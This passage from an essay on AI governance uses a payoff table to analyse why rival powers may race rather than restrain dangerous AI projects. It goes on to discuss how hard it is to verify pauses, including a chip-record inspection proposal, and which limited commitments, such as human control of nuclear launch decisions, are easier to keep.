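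### How rivalry gets in the way of all three

At the A Coruña summit on military AI, only 35 of 85 governments endorsed the declaration. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because none wanted to accept limits that adversaries might ignore. Alvarez raises this worry about acculturation, and it applies to persuasion as well.

Suppose two powers each choose whether to restrain their most dangerous AI projects or to race. At first they consider only the military and economic stakes. Then scientists persuade both governments that racing could produce a model nobody controls, with an expected loss of 2 points for each country. The danger is the same whether one country races or both do.

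| What one power gets | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain, before persuasion | 3 | 0 |
| Race, before persuasion | 4 | 1 |
| Restrain, after persuasion | 3 | −2 |
| Race, after persuasion | 2 | −1 |

Before persuasion, each government is better off racing whatever the other does. Afterwards, each would rather hold back if the other does too, but would still race if the other races. With these numbers, a government should hold back only if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will. Persuasion therefore helps a great deal, but two governments convinced of the danger may still race if neither trusts the other.

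Inspection could give governments the confidence they lack. Gorbachev could let American scientists put seismometers near a Soviet test site because the instruments detected explosions without revealing how the bombs worked. But testing an AI model usually means using it, and inspecting a training run could expose the methods that give a country its lead. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips could keep records so that inspectors could check what a developer had trained without seeing the model itself. No two governments have yet tried this on each other. Until something like it works, a pause is hard to trust. Guterres said in September that "isolated, unverifiable" voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

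Rivalry also weakens the other pathways. Scientists who meet foreign colleagues risk looking disloyal, so they lose some of the trust that made them persuasive. Each power can find friendly countries that approve of what it is already doing. And once a government has used chip controls to hold a rival back, it will struggle to convince that rival that it would ease them in return for safety. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who heard this would have little reason to think safer models would restore access to the chips.

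Fudan University (2026) is more hopeful, calling the long-term prospects for cooperation between the two countries promising. Obligations that don't require either side to give up a lead offer some support for that view. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government has good reason to keep that promise even if it suspects the other of cheating, because it doesn't want its own software to start a war. The incident channel is similar, since a government whose power grid has just failed would want to know whether it is under attack. An obligation to hold back a more capable model is different, because the government that keeps it could fall behind.
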